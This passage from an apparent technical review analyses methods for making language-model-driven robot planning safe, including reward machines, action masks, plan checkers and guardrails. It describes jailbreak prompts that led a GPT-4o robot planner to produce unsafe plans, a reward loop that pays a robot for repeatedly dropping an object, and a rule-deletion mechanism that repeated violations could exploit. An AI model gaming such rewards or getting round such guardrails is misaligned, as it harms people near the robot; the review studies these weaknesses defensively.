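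The model also writes a Python function that returns "true" or "false" for each event, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". Another network converts each instruction into a vector. A conventional reinforcement learning policy receives the observation and the vector for the current machine state, and learns from the sum of the environment's and the machine's rewards. Instructions with similar meanings have similar vectors, so a skill learned for a red key can help with a blue one. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third that combined familiar steps.

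With these machines, agents solved three long grid-world tasks on which the comparison methods made no progress. An agent also learned to gather wood, stone, iron and a diamond in a world similar to Minecraft. On most of five simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, agents succeeded more often than with a reward only for completing the task. Each result is an average of three training runs. The machines printed in the paper reward progress and penalize setbacks, but none contains a "never" rule, so the results are evidence about learning speed rather than safety.

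The event functions also limit the method to simulators. The function for an open door scans every cell of the simulator's map, and a real robot has no such list of cells. Another function checks whether the agent has entered the goal room by testing whether it is in the leftmost five columns, which is labeled an "example check" in a comment in the generated code.

People corrected the machines in three cases:

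- One grid-world machine had no transition for an agent that drops its key.
- Another gave too few intermediate rewards, so a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.
- On the robot-arm tasks, the original rewards led to behavior such as grasping the object and leaving it where it was. A person rescaled the rewards.

The printed reward machine for the robot arm still lets the robot earn more by repeatedly dropping the object than by completing the task. The robot earns 0.20 for approaching the object and 0.40 for grasping it, then loses 0.40 for dropping it, which returns the machine to its first state. Each cycle therefore earns 0.20, and eight cycles earn 1.60, compared with 1.50 for completing the task. Castanyer and colleagues prove that their rewards preserve the best policy if no cycle has a positive total, and they state that all their machines meet this condition,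 but this one does not. A penalty of 0.60 for dropping the object would reduce the cycle's total to zero. They do not report that any robot exploited the cycle.

The printed machine for the diamond task has a different fault. It assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that do not exist, so, read literally, it rewards the agent only for wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, which suggests that the code differs from the printed version. A short program could detect both faults by adding up the rewards around each cycle and checking that each reward belongs to an existing transition.

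### RM-VLM: reading the events from images

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Python functions with a vision-language model that takes images as input. It prompts one model, Gemma-4-31B, for every generation step, without fine-tuning it. The model reads all the task descriptions for an environment and proposes a shared list of facts, such as "the drawer is open". For each task, it then writes a small reward machine for every independent subgoal, and a program combines these machines.

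The model then labels recorded images by answering a question about each fact. Querying it at every step would take too many resources, so Parac, Ardon and colleagues train a small image classifier on its answers. The classifier supplies the labels when the robot acts.

Because some labels are wrong, the method keeps a probability b(u) for each machine state u. If L is the true set of facts and L̃ is the set that the classifier reports, the update is

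$$b_t(u')\;\propto\;\sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\sum_{L:\;\delta_u(u,L)=u'}P(L\mid u)\,P(\tilde L\mid L).$$

P(L̃ | L) comes from measured error rates, which require a set of correctly labeled trajectories. P(L | u) describes which facts are plausible in each machine state. For example, every object in a grid world has a color and a shape, so a classifier report of "red" with no shape is suspect. With the error rates in the paper's example, the method still assigns a 94% probability that the agent has not reached a red object. If the classifier reports both "red" and "circle", the method assigns an 84% probability that the agent has reached one. The policy receives these probabilities with the image, and its main reward is the change in the expected total reward that the machine has given so far.

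The tests covered 12 tasks in a grid world, a simulated robot-arm environment and a 3D room. The belief mattered most for the robot arm, where the labels were least reliable:

| Robot-arm task | Labels accepted as correct | Belief over machine states | Belief with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 87% | 86% |
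| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 73% | 72% |

Part of the gain may come from the reward machines, because those in the first column were simpler and lacked states such as "unlocked". The vision-language model correctly judged whether the window was fully open 59.0% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 63.9% of the time. Its errors have the same effect as a wrong specification, because they make a correct reward machine respond to events that never happened.

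Experts wrote the facts, reward machines and plausibility estimates used to train all these policies. Parac, Ardon and colleagues separately tested the reward machines that the model generated, so their experiments do not cover the whole process from an instruction to a trained robot. The model attempted each of 12 tasks 10 times, and 114 of its 120 machines were equivalent to the expert's. The test for equivalence compared the minimal event sequences, up to 15 steps long, that complete the task. The other six machines were malformed, for example because the same event led to two different states.

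When the model received the expert's list of facts, all 120 machines were correct. Asking for one large machine instead of several small ones worked much worse and failed in all 30 attempts on three of the robot-arm tasks. The high success rate of the small machines is encouraging, but the instructions were hard to misunderstand, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle."

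A correct reward machine also does not make the learned policy safe. In one task, the agent had to collect three balls in order and never pick up a box. It succeeded in 56% of episodes, and in 58% with perfect labels. The success rate does not distinguish taking a box from failing to finish. With a solver, the same specification would have constrained the path, but here it only shaped the reward.

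The three systems differ in what they train:

| System | What the foundation model writes | Is it fine-tuned? | What produces the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues | STL formula | Yes, for translation | A solver |
| ARM-FM | Reward machine, event functions, instructions | No | A separately trained policy |
| RM-VLM | Facts, reward machine, image labels | No | A separately trained policy |

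### Catching a wrong specification

Automatic checks work well for detecting malformed machines, cycles that give reward, and conflicting requirements. A well-formed specification with the wrong meaning is harder to detect because it is consistent, so someone has to compare it with what the user wanted.

One way to catch translation errors is to generate two translations and search for a trajectory that satisfies only one of them. For a drone, the search could return a path that reaches the goal before an intermediate target. A user who can't read temporal logic can still say whether that path is acceptable. Voting among several candidate formulas, as in the planning system SELP, doesn't require a user but misses errors that the model makes every time.

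Specifications written by experts need the same scrutiny. The person who corrected the robot-arm rewards in ARM-FM left in a cycle that rewards the robot for dropping the object. In the verification method of Yang and colleagues, a system designer supplies the rules and the model checker takes them as given. If a program fails, the procedure revises the task description or the language model, never the rules. A mistaken rule would therefore exclude correct programs from the training data and teach the model to avoid them.

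Developers can find many such mistakes by testing the rules on a few behaviors whose verdicts they already know, such as a robot that does nothing, one that completes the task correctly and one that does the steps in the wrong order. Testing the robot that does nothing would have shown that a parked car satisfies most of the driving rules in DPO-AF.

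## Enforcing the rules when the plan is generated or executed

If the specification is correct, a developer can enforce it without relying on what the model has learned. A program can check each action against the specification and block any that violate it, whether the model is still writing the plan, has just finished it or is already controlling the robot. A later check can use more information about the robot's surroundings, but it leaves the robot fewer alternatives.

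### Masking actions while the model writes

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, accepted for the 2025 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation) intervenes earliest, while the language model is writing the plan. It translates the user's command into LTL, then removes unsafe actions from the model's choices.

The translation step uses a vote. For each command, a language model writes 20 paraphrases, and a fine-tuned translator writes 10 formulas for each. A program groups the 200 formulas by meaning and picks the largest group. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for a robot arm.

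Wu and colleagues argue that voting gives high confidence whenever a model is right more than half the time, but this holds only if the model's errors are independent. If 200 independent formulas were each right 88.4% of the time, the majority would practically never be wrong, yet the vote failed on 2% of the drone commands.

Next, the system turns the chosen formula into an automaton and follows the plan through it. An action is acceptable if the automaton can still reach an accepting state afterward. With q as the current automaton state, p(a) as the model's probability for action a, and V as the set of states from which acceptance is still possible, the full mask is

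$$p'(a)=\frac{p(a)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(q,a)\in V]}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(q,a')\in V]}.$$

In the paper's example, the drone must not visit landmark A before landmark B. The model has written "Goto" and now chooses a destination:

| Destination | Model's probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark A | 0.75 | 0 |
| Landmark B | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Landmark D | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.08 |

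The model first picks A. The automaton moves to a state with no path to acceptance, so the program sets A's probability to zero and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.25. The model draws again and picks B, which passes. SELP checks only the actions the model draws, which saves time when the first choice is acceptable.

### What the mask and the training each contribute

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the planner, Llama2-7b, on tens of thousands of plans that satisfied their formulas and had the shortest execution time among the candidates in simulation. In the drone task, a drone visits rooms in a building, and in the tabletop task, an arm moves blocks from racks into boxes. The tests had 500 problems with one to five rules each, in building and table layouts not used in training.

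| Method | Drone: safe rate | Drone: planning time | Tabletop: safe rate | Tabletop: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
| Exhaustive search | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
| SELP without training on plans | 77.8% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 11.9 s |
| SELP without the mask | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
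| SELP trained on the other task | 86.6% | 4.8 s | 87.2% | 7.5 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

Safety Chip, from *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), also monitors each action with an LTL automaton. When an action violates a rule, the system prompts GPT-4 to analyze the violation and generate another action. This method more than doubled GPT-4's safe rate without any training, but the repeated queries took several times as long as SELP's mask.

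Without training on plans, the masked model completed only 84.6% of the drone tasks, and its safe plans took 968 time steps to fly instead of 582. The mask removes forbidden actions but doesn't indicate which permitted action brings the drone closer to finishing. The model learns this from training, and some of what it learns transfers between the two tasks.

Wrong formulas are the likely cause of the remaining 4.8% of drone failures, since a working mask should never allow a violation, and every drone plan completed its task, which rules out timeouts. If the 98.0% accuracy applies to single rules, a command with three rules has an entirely correct formula only about 94% of the time.

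One formula in the paper illustrates the danger. The rule is that a drone that visits the green room may afterward visit the purple room or the blue room, but not both. The printed translation is

$$\Box\,\text{green}\to\big((\Diamond\,\text{purple}\oplus\Diamond\,\text{blue})\vee(\Box\neg\text{purple}\wedge\Box\neg\text{blue})\big),$$

where ⊕ means "one but not both". By the usual conventions, "always" applies only to "green", so the rule binds only a drone that never leaves the green room. The missing brackets may be a printing error, but a mask would enforce the wrong formula just as strictly as the right one.

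Masking one step at a time can also lead the model into plans it is bad at completing. Suppose a model chooses the north corridor 90% of the time and the south corridor 10% of the time. Its later actions follow the rules in 1% of plans through the north and 90% of plans through the south. Without the mask, 91% of the model's compliant plans would go south. The mask permits both corridors at the first step, so 90% of masked plans still go north, and the mask then has to change later actions in most of them. This may be why the mask increased the drone's average flight time from 541 to 582 time steps.

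### Dead ends

SELP checks whether an action is acceptable using only the automaton, so it does not check whether the robot can physically do what the automaton still requires. Suppose the workshop robot from the reward machine example enters a side room whose only exit leads through the hot zone. The automaton tracks the tool, the part and the hot zone but not the doors, so it still contains a path to success and the mask lets the robot in. The robot then cannot leave without breaking the rule, and if moving is its only action, the mask forbids every continuation.

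Checking pairs of automaton states and world states, as DPO-AF does for whole controllers, would reveal the trap at the door. The number of pairs to check depends on the task. The drone formulas give automata with 354 states on average, and the building has 12 rooms, so there are only about 4,200 pairs. The table has 16 blocks, each on a rack or in a box, which allows 65,536 arrangements. With an average of 338 automaton states, that makes about 22 million pairs.

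Wu and colleagues did not design a response for when SELP finds no safe plan, although they note that the system could generate another plan. It could also delete the last few actions and continue, or refuse the task. Refusing is harmless as long as the robot has not moved. A drone in the air or a car in traffic cannot simply stop, so a system that blocks actions during execution needs a safe fallback, such as landing or pulling over.

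### Robot models that output movements

Many robot foundation models produce movements instead of written actions, so the rules must refer to positions and times. *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2024) adds STL specifications to trajectory planning with transformers that generate a path piece by piece, and reports 74.3% higher specification satisfaction than its baselines. According to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a 2025 system by Kapoor and others uses STL during generation to mask continuations or reduce their probability.

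If SELP had cut landmark A's probability to a twentieth of its original value instead of zero, the model would still have chosen A about 13% of the time. According to the survey, even a strict block covers only the encoded constraint and the interface through which it acts. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) also applies STL to robot foundation models at run time, for requirements such as task sequences, deadlines and safety conditions that must hold throughout execution.

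Another option is to generate several candidates and choose among them. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), a robot policy proposes K short action sequences, called chunks. A second network predicts which facts each chunk A will change, which gives a probability for every next automaton state q′. The score of a chunk is

$$U(A)=\sum_{q'}P(q'\mid A)\,v(q'),$$

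where v(q′) is the value of that state, and the robot executes the chunk with the highest score.

This weighs progress against risk. If "done" is worth 1, "waiting" 0.5 and "failed" 0, a chunk with a 70% chance of finishing and a 30% chance of breaking a rule scores 0.7. The robot would choose it over a chunk that is certain to keep it waiting, which scores 0.5. A strongly negative value for "failed" would reverse the choice. The selection rule has no minimum score, so if all K chunks are dangerous, the robot executes the least bad of them unless the developer adds a threshold. For rules that become known only at run time, such as a region to avoid, the controller can adjust the chosen chunk using STL robustness.

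### Checking the finished plan and trying again

A check on complete plans does not need access to the model's probabilities, so it works with any model. SafePilot, the system that returns failed plans to the model with feedback, is of this kind. Fan and colleagues combined it with Qwen3-14B before and after SafeGen-LLM's training:

| | Blocksworld | Ferry | Grippers | Spanner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
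| Untrained, alone | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Untrained, with SafePilot | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Trained, alone | 88% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Trained, with SafePilot | 94% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Average retries, untrained | 3.50 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 4.13 |
| Average retries, trained | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The retry counts apparently include the first attempt, because Fan and colleagues describe 1.00 as a single pass. The limit seems to be five attempts, since the untrained model used exactly five in both domains where it never succeeded.

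In Grippers, half of the problems failed after five attempts each, which contributes 2.5 to the average of 3.0 attempts. The remaining 0.5 means that every success came on the first attempt. Yet the same model solved only 2% of these problems on its own, so SafePilot must have changed more than the number of attempts, perhaps the prompt. The rise from 1% to 25% therefore does not measure only the benefit of retrying. In Blocksworld, the same calculation gives an average of two attempts per success, which suggests that feedback did help there.

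Retrying helped the trained model less than expected. If each attempt at a Blocksworld problem had an independent 88% chance of success, five attempts would almost never all fail, but 6% of the problems in the test remained unsolved. The model evidently repeats its mistakes on certain problems, and more attempts help little with those.

Training and checking compensate for each other's weaknesses. The trained model still writes a few unsafe plans, which would reach the robot without a check. In tests by Fan and colleagues, 0.5% of plans were unsafe when the prompts used PDDL3, and 4.0% were unsafe when the prompts described the same problems in plain English. If the model isn't trained, the check rejects nearly all of its plans and leaves the robot without one in three out of four tasks.

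Training also makes the plans that pass the check more likely to be safe, because the checker receives fewer unsafe plans for every correct one. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe plans, for example because its map is slightly out of date. The untrained model wrote correct plans 1% of the time and unsafe ones 11.5% of the time, so about one accepted plan in ten would be unsafe. The trained model's rates of 95.5% and 0.5% reduce this to about one in 19,000.

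### RoboGuard: writing the rules from the robot's map

SELP and SafePilot take their rules from the user, so they assume that the user wants the robot to be safe and knows where the dangers are. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. In its system, RoboGuard, the designer writes a few general rules in advance. The experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

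While the robot operates, a separate language model receives these rules, a description of the robot's functions and the current world model. The world model is a graph of regions and objects, with edges that show which regions connect and which regions the robot can reach each object from. The language model reasons step by step about what each rule means in the current environment and writes an LTL formula for it. For example, if a person is standing in region 2, the rule against harm might become "never go to region 2". This language model never receives the user's instructions, so they cannot cause it to drop a rule.

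The second stage converts the planner's proposal into a sequence of actions and runs it through the automaton for the combined formulas. If the final state is accepting, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the safety specification instead. Ravichandran and colleagues say the result follows the user's wishes as far as safety permits, but the printed algorithm accepts or rejects the whole plan. After a rejection, a robot could satisfy a specification made of "never" rules by standing still.

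They prove that the second stage always returns an output that is safe according to the generated formulas. The theorem does not guarantee that these formulas cover every danger, and the failures in their experiments came from missing or wrong formulas. In some scenarios, the model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

The tests of RoboGuard used a GPT-4o planner and seven kinds of harmful request, in ten wordings and three simulated settings. Without RoboGuard, the planner refused almost all of the plain requests. Against prompts designed to overcome these refusals, it produced unsafe plans in up to 92.3% of cases, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When the adversary could also inspect the guardrail's internal state, the rate of unsafe plans was 5.2%. Removing step-by-step reasoning raised the rate from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of environments.

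On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests that used manipulative prompts and allowed all ten safe tasks. But ten tasks is a small sample, and even if RoboGuard wrongly rejected a quarter of all safe tasks, it would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. The safe tasks were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, since they only involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas.

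RoboGuard's constraints depend on what the robot perceives. In one run on the real robot, the planner's task was to find a person and collide with them. At first the world model contained no person, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and the robot explored freely. RoboGuard added the constraint only after the robot detected someone, and would not have done so if the detector had missed the person. Ravichandran and colleagues say their method requires an accurate world model.

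### LogicGuard: learning rules from failed attempts

Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, generate rules from the robot's past behavior instead. One language model, the actor, chooses the next action. A program checks the action against the current LTL rules and, if it breaks one, tells the actor which rule and asks for another action. A second language model, the critic, reads completed runs and writes new rules of the form

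$$\Box(\varphi_s\to\bigcirc\,\varphi_a),$$

where φ_s describes a situation and φ_a allows or forbids an action. In the game Minecraft, for example, an agent that has a wooden pickaxe may not make another.

Many of these rules concern efficiency. In their experiments, Gokhale and colleagues used only rules from the critic, with no safety rules from experts. On 100 simulated household tasks, completion rose from 47% to 72%. But the critic studied the failed tasks, and the agent then retried them up to twice. The comparison did not include an agent that got two more attempts without the new rules, so the rules may account for only part of the gain. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%. "Unsafe" actions there include attempts to mine a block without the right tool, so the drop is evidence of greater competence rather than of safety around people.

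If LogicGuard's rules together forbid every action, the system falls back to a minimal set of hand-written rules, and the critic later revises the conflicting rules. The system also deletes any rule that the actor triggers too often. Deletion is sensible for a rule about pickaxes, since a wrong rule would otherwise block the agent indefinitely. It would be dangerous for a safety rule, because an actor that kept trying to enter the hot zone would eventually cause the system to delete the rule against it. A developer who adds safety rules must therefore exempt them from deletion.

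### HERACLEs: asking for help when the model is unsure

All of these systems check actions against a formula, but an action can be wrong without violating the formula. If the task is "bring a drink", an automaton cannot determine which drink the user meant. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), a different team from SafeNet's, present HERACLEs in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*. HERACLEs asks for help when it estimates that the language model is too unsure to act.

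The mission is an LTL formula whose facts are subtasks in plain English, such as π₁, "deliver the apple to E". A symbolic planner follows the formula's automaton, selects the next subtask and lists any subtasks the robot must not complete in the meantime. The language model then plans only the selected subtask. At each step, it gives every possible action a score g, and the robot has to decide whether the best score is good enough.

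Conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning such scores into sets with a known error rate, determines the threshold. It needs calibration missions for which people have worked out the correct actions. For each mission, the program records the lowest score the model gave to a correct action at any step. If there are 20 calibration missions and the user wants 90% reliability, the threshold is the second-lowest of the 20 recorded scores.

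If the new mission comes from the same source as the others, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks. A correct action falls below the threshold only if that score ranks among the lowest two, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%.

At each step, the robot considers every action whose score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and scores of 0.8 for "go to the Coke" and 0.1 for "go to the water", only the first action qualifies, and the robot carries it out. With scores of 0.55 and 0.35, both qualify, so the robot asks the symbolic planner for a different subtask and asks a person for help only if there is none. The procedure does not cover the case where no action exceeds the threshold. Wang, Tong and colleagues state that the top-scoring action always does, which is false in this case. An implementation should ask for help here too.

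The theorem states that, for a chosen error rate α,

$$P(\text{the robot completes the mission})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee requires test and calibration missions to be independent samples from the same distribution. The missions must also be feasible, the robot must carry out each action without error, the symbolic planner must find a solution whenever one exists, and users must answer correctly. The probability is an average over possible missions and calibration sets, so a particular kind of mission may fail more often. A robot calibrated on deliveries in one building has no guarantee in another building with different objects and instructions.

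The guarantee also covers mission completion, not safety, so it allows a share α of missions to fail in any way, including harmfully. Because HERACLEs excludes the "always" operator, a user can require that one subtask not happen before another, but not that something never happen.

In simulated pick-and-place missions, the success rates met their targets:

| Model and target | Success rate | Help rate, HERACLEs | Help rate, KnowNo |
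|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13b, 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2-13b, 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3-8b, 90% | 91.0% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8b, 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

KnowNo also uses conformal prediction, but its language model has to plan the whole mission from a description in English. HERACLEs needs less help than KnowNo during the mission partly because a person has already split the mission into subtasks and written the formula. Wang, Tong and colleagues tested the effect of this splitting on a mission of four deliveries. When each delivery was its own subtask, the help rate was 10%. It rose to 35% when they merged two deliveries into one subtask, to 50% with three, and to 85% when the whole mission was a single subtask.

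## Comparison with classical planners and larger general models

A developer who has written the safety rules in PDDL3 can look for a safe plan without fine-tuning a model, either by running a classical planner or by asking a large commercial model to write one. Whether fine-tuning a small model is worthwhile depends on how it compares with both, but researchers have rarely tested all three on the same problems.

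### Hard problems with a 300-second limit

Fan and colleagues gave 48 Blocksworld problems and 48 Grippers problems to GPT-5.2 and two classical planners. The planners were OPTIC, which had also produced the training plans, and Fast Downward, a widely used search program.

| Planner | Blocksworld solved | Average time | Grippers solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 (100%) | 102.3 s | 48 (100%) | 102.6 s |
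| OPTIC | 22 (45.8%) | 101.4 s | 31 (64.6%) | 148.1 s |
| Fast Downward | 13 (27.1%) | 218.4 s | 7 (14.6%) | 255.8 s |

The result supports using a large general model on big problems, but it is not evidence for fine-tuning a small one, because the test did not include the fine-tuned models.

Fan and colleagues do not say whether the planning problems included safety rules. The standard version of Fast Downward does not accept PDDL3 constraints, so if all three planners received the same files, the files probably contained no such constraints and the test measured ordinary planning. If only GPT-5.2 and OPTIC received the rules, Fast Downward was solving a different task.

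Fast Downward's results also depend on its settings. It can look for any valid plan or for a provably shortest one, which usually takes far longer, and Fan and colleagues do not report which they chose. Seven out of 48 is surprisingly low for a search that accepts any plan, since a robot can solve a Grippers problem by carrying the objects over a few at a time. Corrêa and colleagues ran LAMA, a configuration of Fast Downward that accepts any valid plan, on 45 Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. It solved 28 of them, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

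OPTIC's average time on Blocksworld is also hard to explain. If its 26 failures had each run for 300 seconds, the average over all 48 problems would have been at least 162.5 seconds, but the reported average is 101.4. Either the average leaves out failures, or OPTIC stopped early on many problems, perhaps because it ran out of memory.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on 41 Blocksworld problems with 10 to 50 blocks. Both classical planners reached the 300-second limit on many of the larger problems but solved some of them faster than smaller ones, because difficulty depends on the arrangement of the blocks as well as their number. GPT-5.6 Sol's response time was comparatively stable. That is useful only if its plans are valid, and Xu and colleagues give no overall success rate for this test.

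### General models on smaller problems with safety rules

Fan and colleagues compared their models with GPT-5 Nano instead of GPT-5.2 on their regular test problems, which include safety rules. GPT-5 Nano solved 18% of the Blocksworld problems and 20% of the Ferry problems, while the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B solved 88% and 96%. The two were close on Grippers, at 94% and 98%.

Fan and colleagues describe this as outperforming "frontier models with orders of magnitude more parameters". But GPT-5 Nano is the smallest model in its family, and OpenAI has not published its size. The comparison's obvious omission is GPT-5.2, which had just solved all the much harder Blocksworld problems. Running it on all 200 test problems would have taken little more than an hour, at about 102 seconds per problem and with the five parallel requests the team used for commercial models.

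Xu and colleagues chose stronger opponents for SLoSa's main test.

| Model | Success | Unsafe | Impossible action | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 0.5% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 55.5% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuned models, 4 to 14 billion parameters | 70.5–76.0% | 0.0–0.5% | 18.0–25.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

They conclude that scale does not replace safety-aware training. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because the large models failed on the mechanics of the actions and hardly ever broke a safety rule in a plan that was otherwise executable.

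The test conditions may explain much of this. In SLoSa's comparison, all models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, whereas GPT-5.2 spent over 100 seconds on each of Fan and colleagues' hard problems. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, found that turning reasoning on raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's share of workable plans by 47.8 percentage points, although two Qwen3 models got worse. SLoSa's comparison is fair for immediate answers but may greatly underestimate how well the general models perform when developers use them normally.

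No published work appears to have tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on planning with formal temporal rules. Its robotics results measure task success. In *Harness VLA* (2026), it directed a separate model that moved the robot, and completed 741 of 800 simulated tasks in one benchmark and 148 of 250 in another. It succeeded on 42.5% of the second benchmark's unfamiliar multi-step tasks, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.5. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports near-maximum scores on many isolated benchmarks but lists long-horizon reasoning, recovery from failures and safety among the remaining problems.

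*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes a typical mistake. Astra had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside, but the open drawer blocked its access to the bowl. A validator would catch this error only if its world model included the space an open drawer takes up.

### Training data that comes from a solver

In SafeGen-LLM, the planner OPTIC solved every training and test problem before the model received it. OPTIC would therefore score 100% on that test if given as much time as it had during data generation, while the best fine-tuned model scored 95.5%. SLoSa also keeps only problems that a planner has solved. Neither experiment shows a fine-tuned model solving a problem that its planner could not.

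SFT cannot easily take a model beyond the plans in its training data, because a problem without a plan gives it no example to copy. Reinforcement learning could, since it needs only a validator, and checking a plan takes far less computation than finding one. But the model must sometimes write a better plan by chance, and both teams still relied on a solver to compute partial credit.

Another drawback of using one solver plan per problem is that the model may memorize it. *CARL* (2026) suggests that SFT may have this effect, and reports that reinforcement learning improved planning more than SFT did.

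Developers can also generate training examples without search by taking random legal actions from a starting state and using the final state as the goal. They could add safety rules by keeping only the random walks that satisfy them. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) compared such walks with plans from Fast Downward, but without safety rules.

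### Longer problems

Emami, Qiang and Graf fine-tuned Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. They trained three models on each of three kinds of plans, using the same amount of each kind. They then tested the models on 166 new problems of the same size and 261 problems with six to ten blocks. The table gives the share of problems in which the model's plan reached the goal.

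| Training plans | 3–5 blocks | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Fast Downward | 100% | 59% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Random walks that never revisit a state | 99% | 53% | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Plain random walks | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding one block lowered the best group of models' score by about 40 points. Models trained on walks without revisits did nearly as well as those trained on the solver's plans at six and seven blocks, and the three solver-trained models varied so much (a standard deviation of 27 points at six blocks) that the small gap means little. Generating training data without a solver is therefore a realistic option, but it does not solve the drop in performance on longer problems.

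On six-block problems, 72% of the plans from models trained on plain random walks contained only legal actions, but none reached the goal. One likely reason is that their training plans had at most five actions. Emami and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activations, and these could still separate legal from illegal next actions on the larger problems. The network therefore encoded which actions were legal, but that was not enough to produce a working plan.

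SafeNet's decline on larger maps fits this pattern, although its training data included large maps. SafeGen-LLM was trained and tested on Blocksworld problems with three to six blocks, so its 88% doesn't measure its performance on problems with ten. Corrêa and colleagues used problems with 5 to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45, and Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 29.

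### Renamed symbols and unfamiliar domains

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* reports that Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on 40,000 problems from ten planning domains, solved 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains. Average success fell to 71.4% for a version trained on problems with meaningless names for every object, fact and action, and to 72.2% for another trained on plans without step numbers and brackets.

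They interpret these drops as evidence that the model depends on surface form, but their results for individual domains suggest more caution, because most of each drop comes from a single domain. With meaningless names, success in the Maintenance domain fell from 98% to zero, while the average across the other domains fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%. With the compact format, success in Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%, while the average across the other domains fell from 82.1% to 79.8%. Unstable training could explain part of both collapses, since the team trained each version only once, and even the original model's Blocksworld score moved from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three passes through the data.

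No version solved any problems from Rover or Briefcase, two domains absent from training, in tests of 250 problems each. Reinforcement learning with VAL did not help. The plans mostly used correct syntax and respected preconditions, but they went in circles or wandered without approaching the goal, much like those of the models trained on plain random walks.

A larger model or more training domains might do better, so the result of zero does not show that a 14-billion-parameter planner would also fail. But SafeGen-LLM's "cross-domain" evaluation did not include this test. Neither study of generalization included safety rules.

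Large models also solve fewer tasks when names carry no meaning. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names in their 360 tasks with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks, down from 245, and GPT-5 solved 152, down from 205. The change does not affect classical planners. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. In the four domains it never recognized, it still solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the original names.

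*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for training. Reinforcement learning with solver feedback greatly improved the model's performance on a renamed version of Blocksworld. It also improved performance on trip planning and calendar scheduling, which the model was not trained on. The model learned to turn a task description into a symbolic structure, so the result may apply better to models that write specifications than to models that write plans.

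### The case for each approach

With a suitable search method and enough time and memory, classical planners find a plan whenever one exists and can establish when none does. A language model lacks this completeness, and checking its plans with VAL only removes the invalid ones. SafeGen-LLM's prompt forbids any output except plan steps, which leaves the model no way to report that a request is impossible. Its test problems were all solvable, so the experiments do not show what it would do with an impossible one.

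Large models can handle a broad range of tasks and have some ability to notice dangers that nobody has written down. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 robot tasks whose prompts did not state which actions were dangerous. In one example, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. A classical planner without a rule about children could leave the knife on the table, since that plan is short and reaches the goal.

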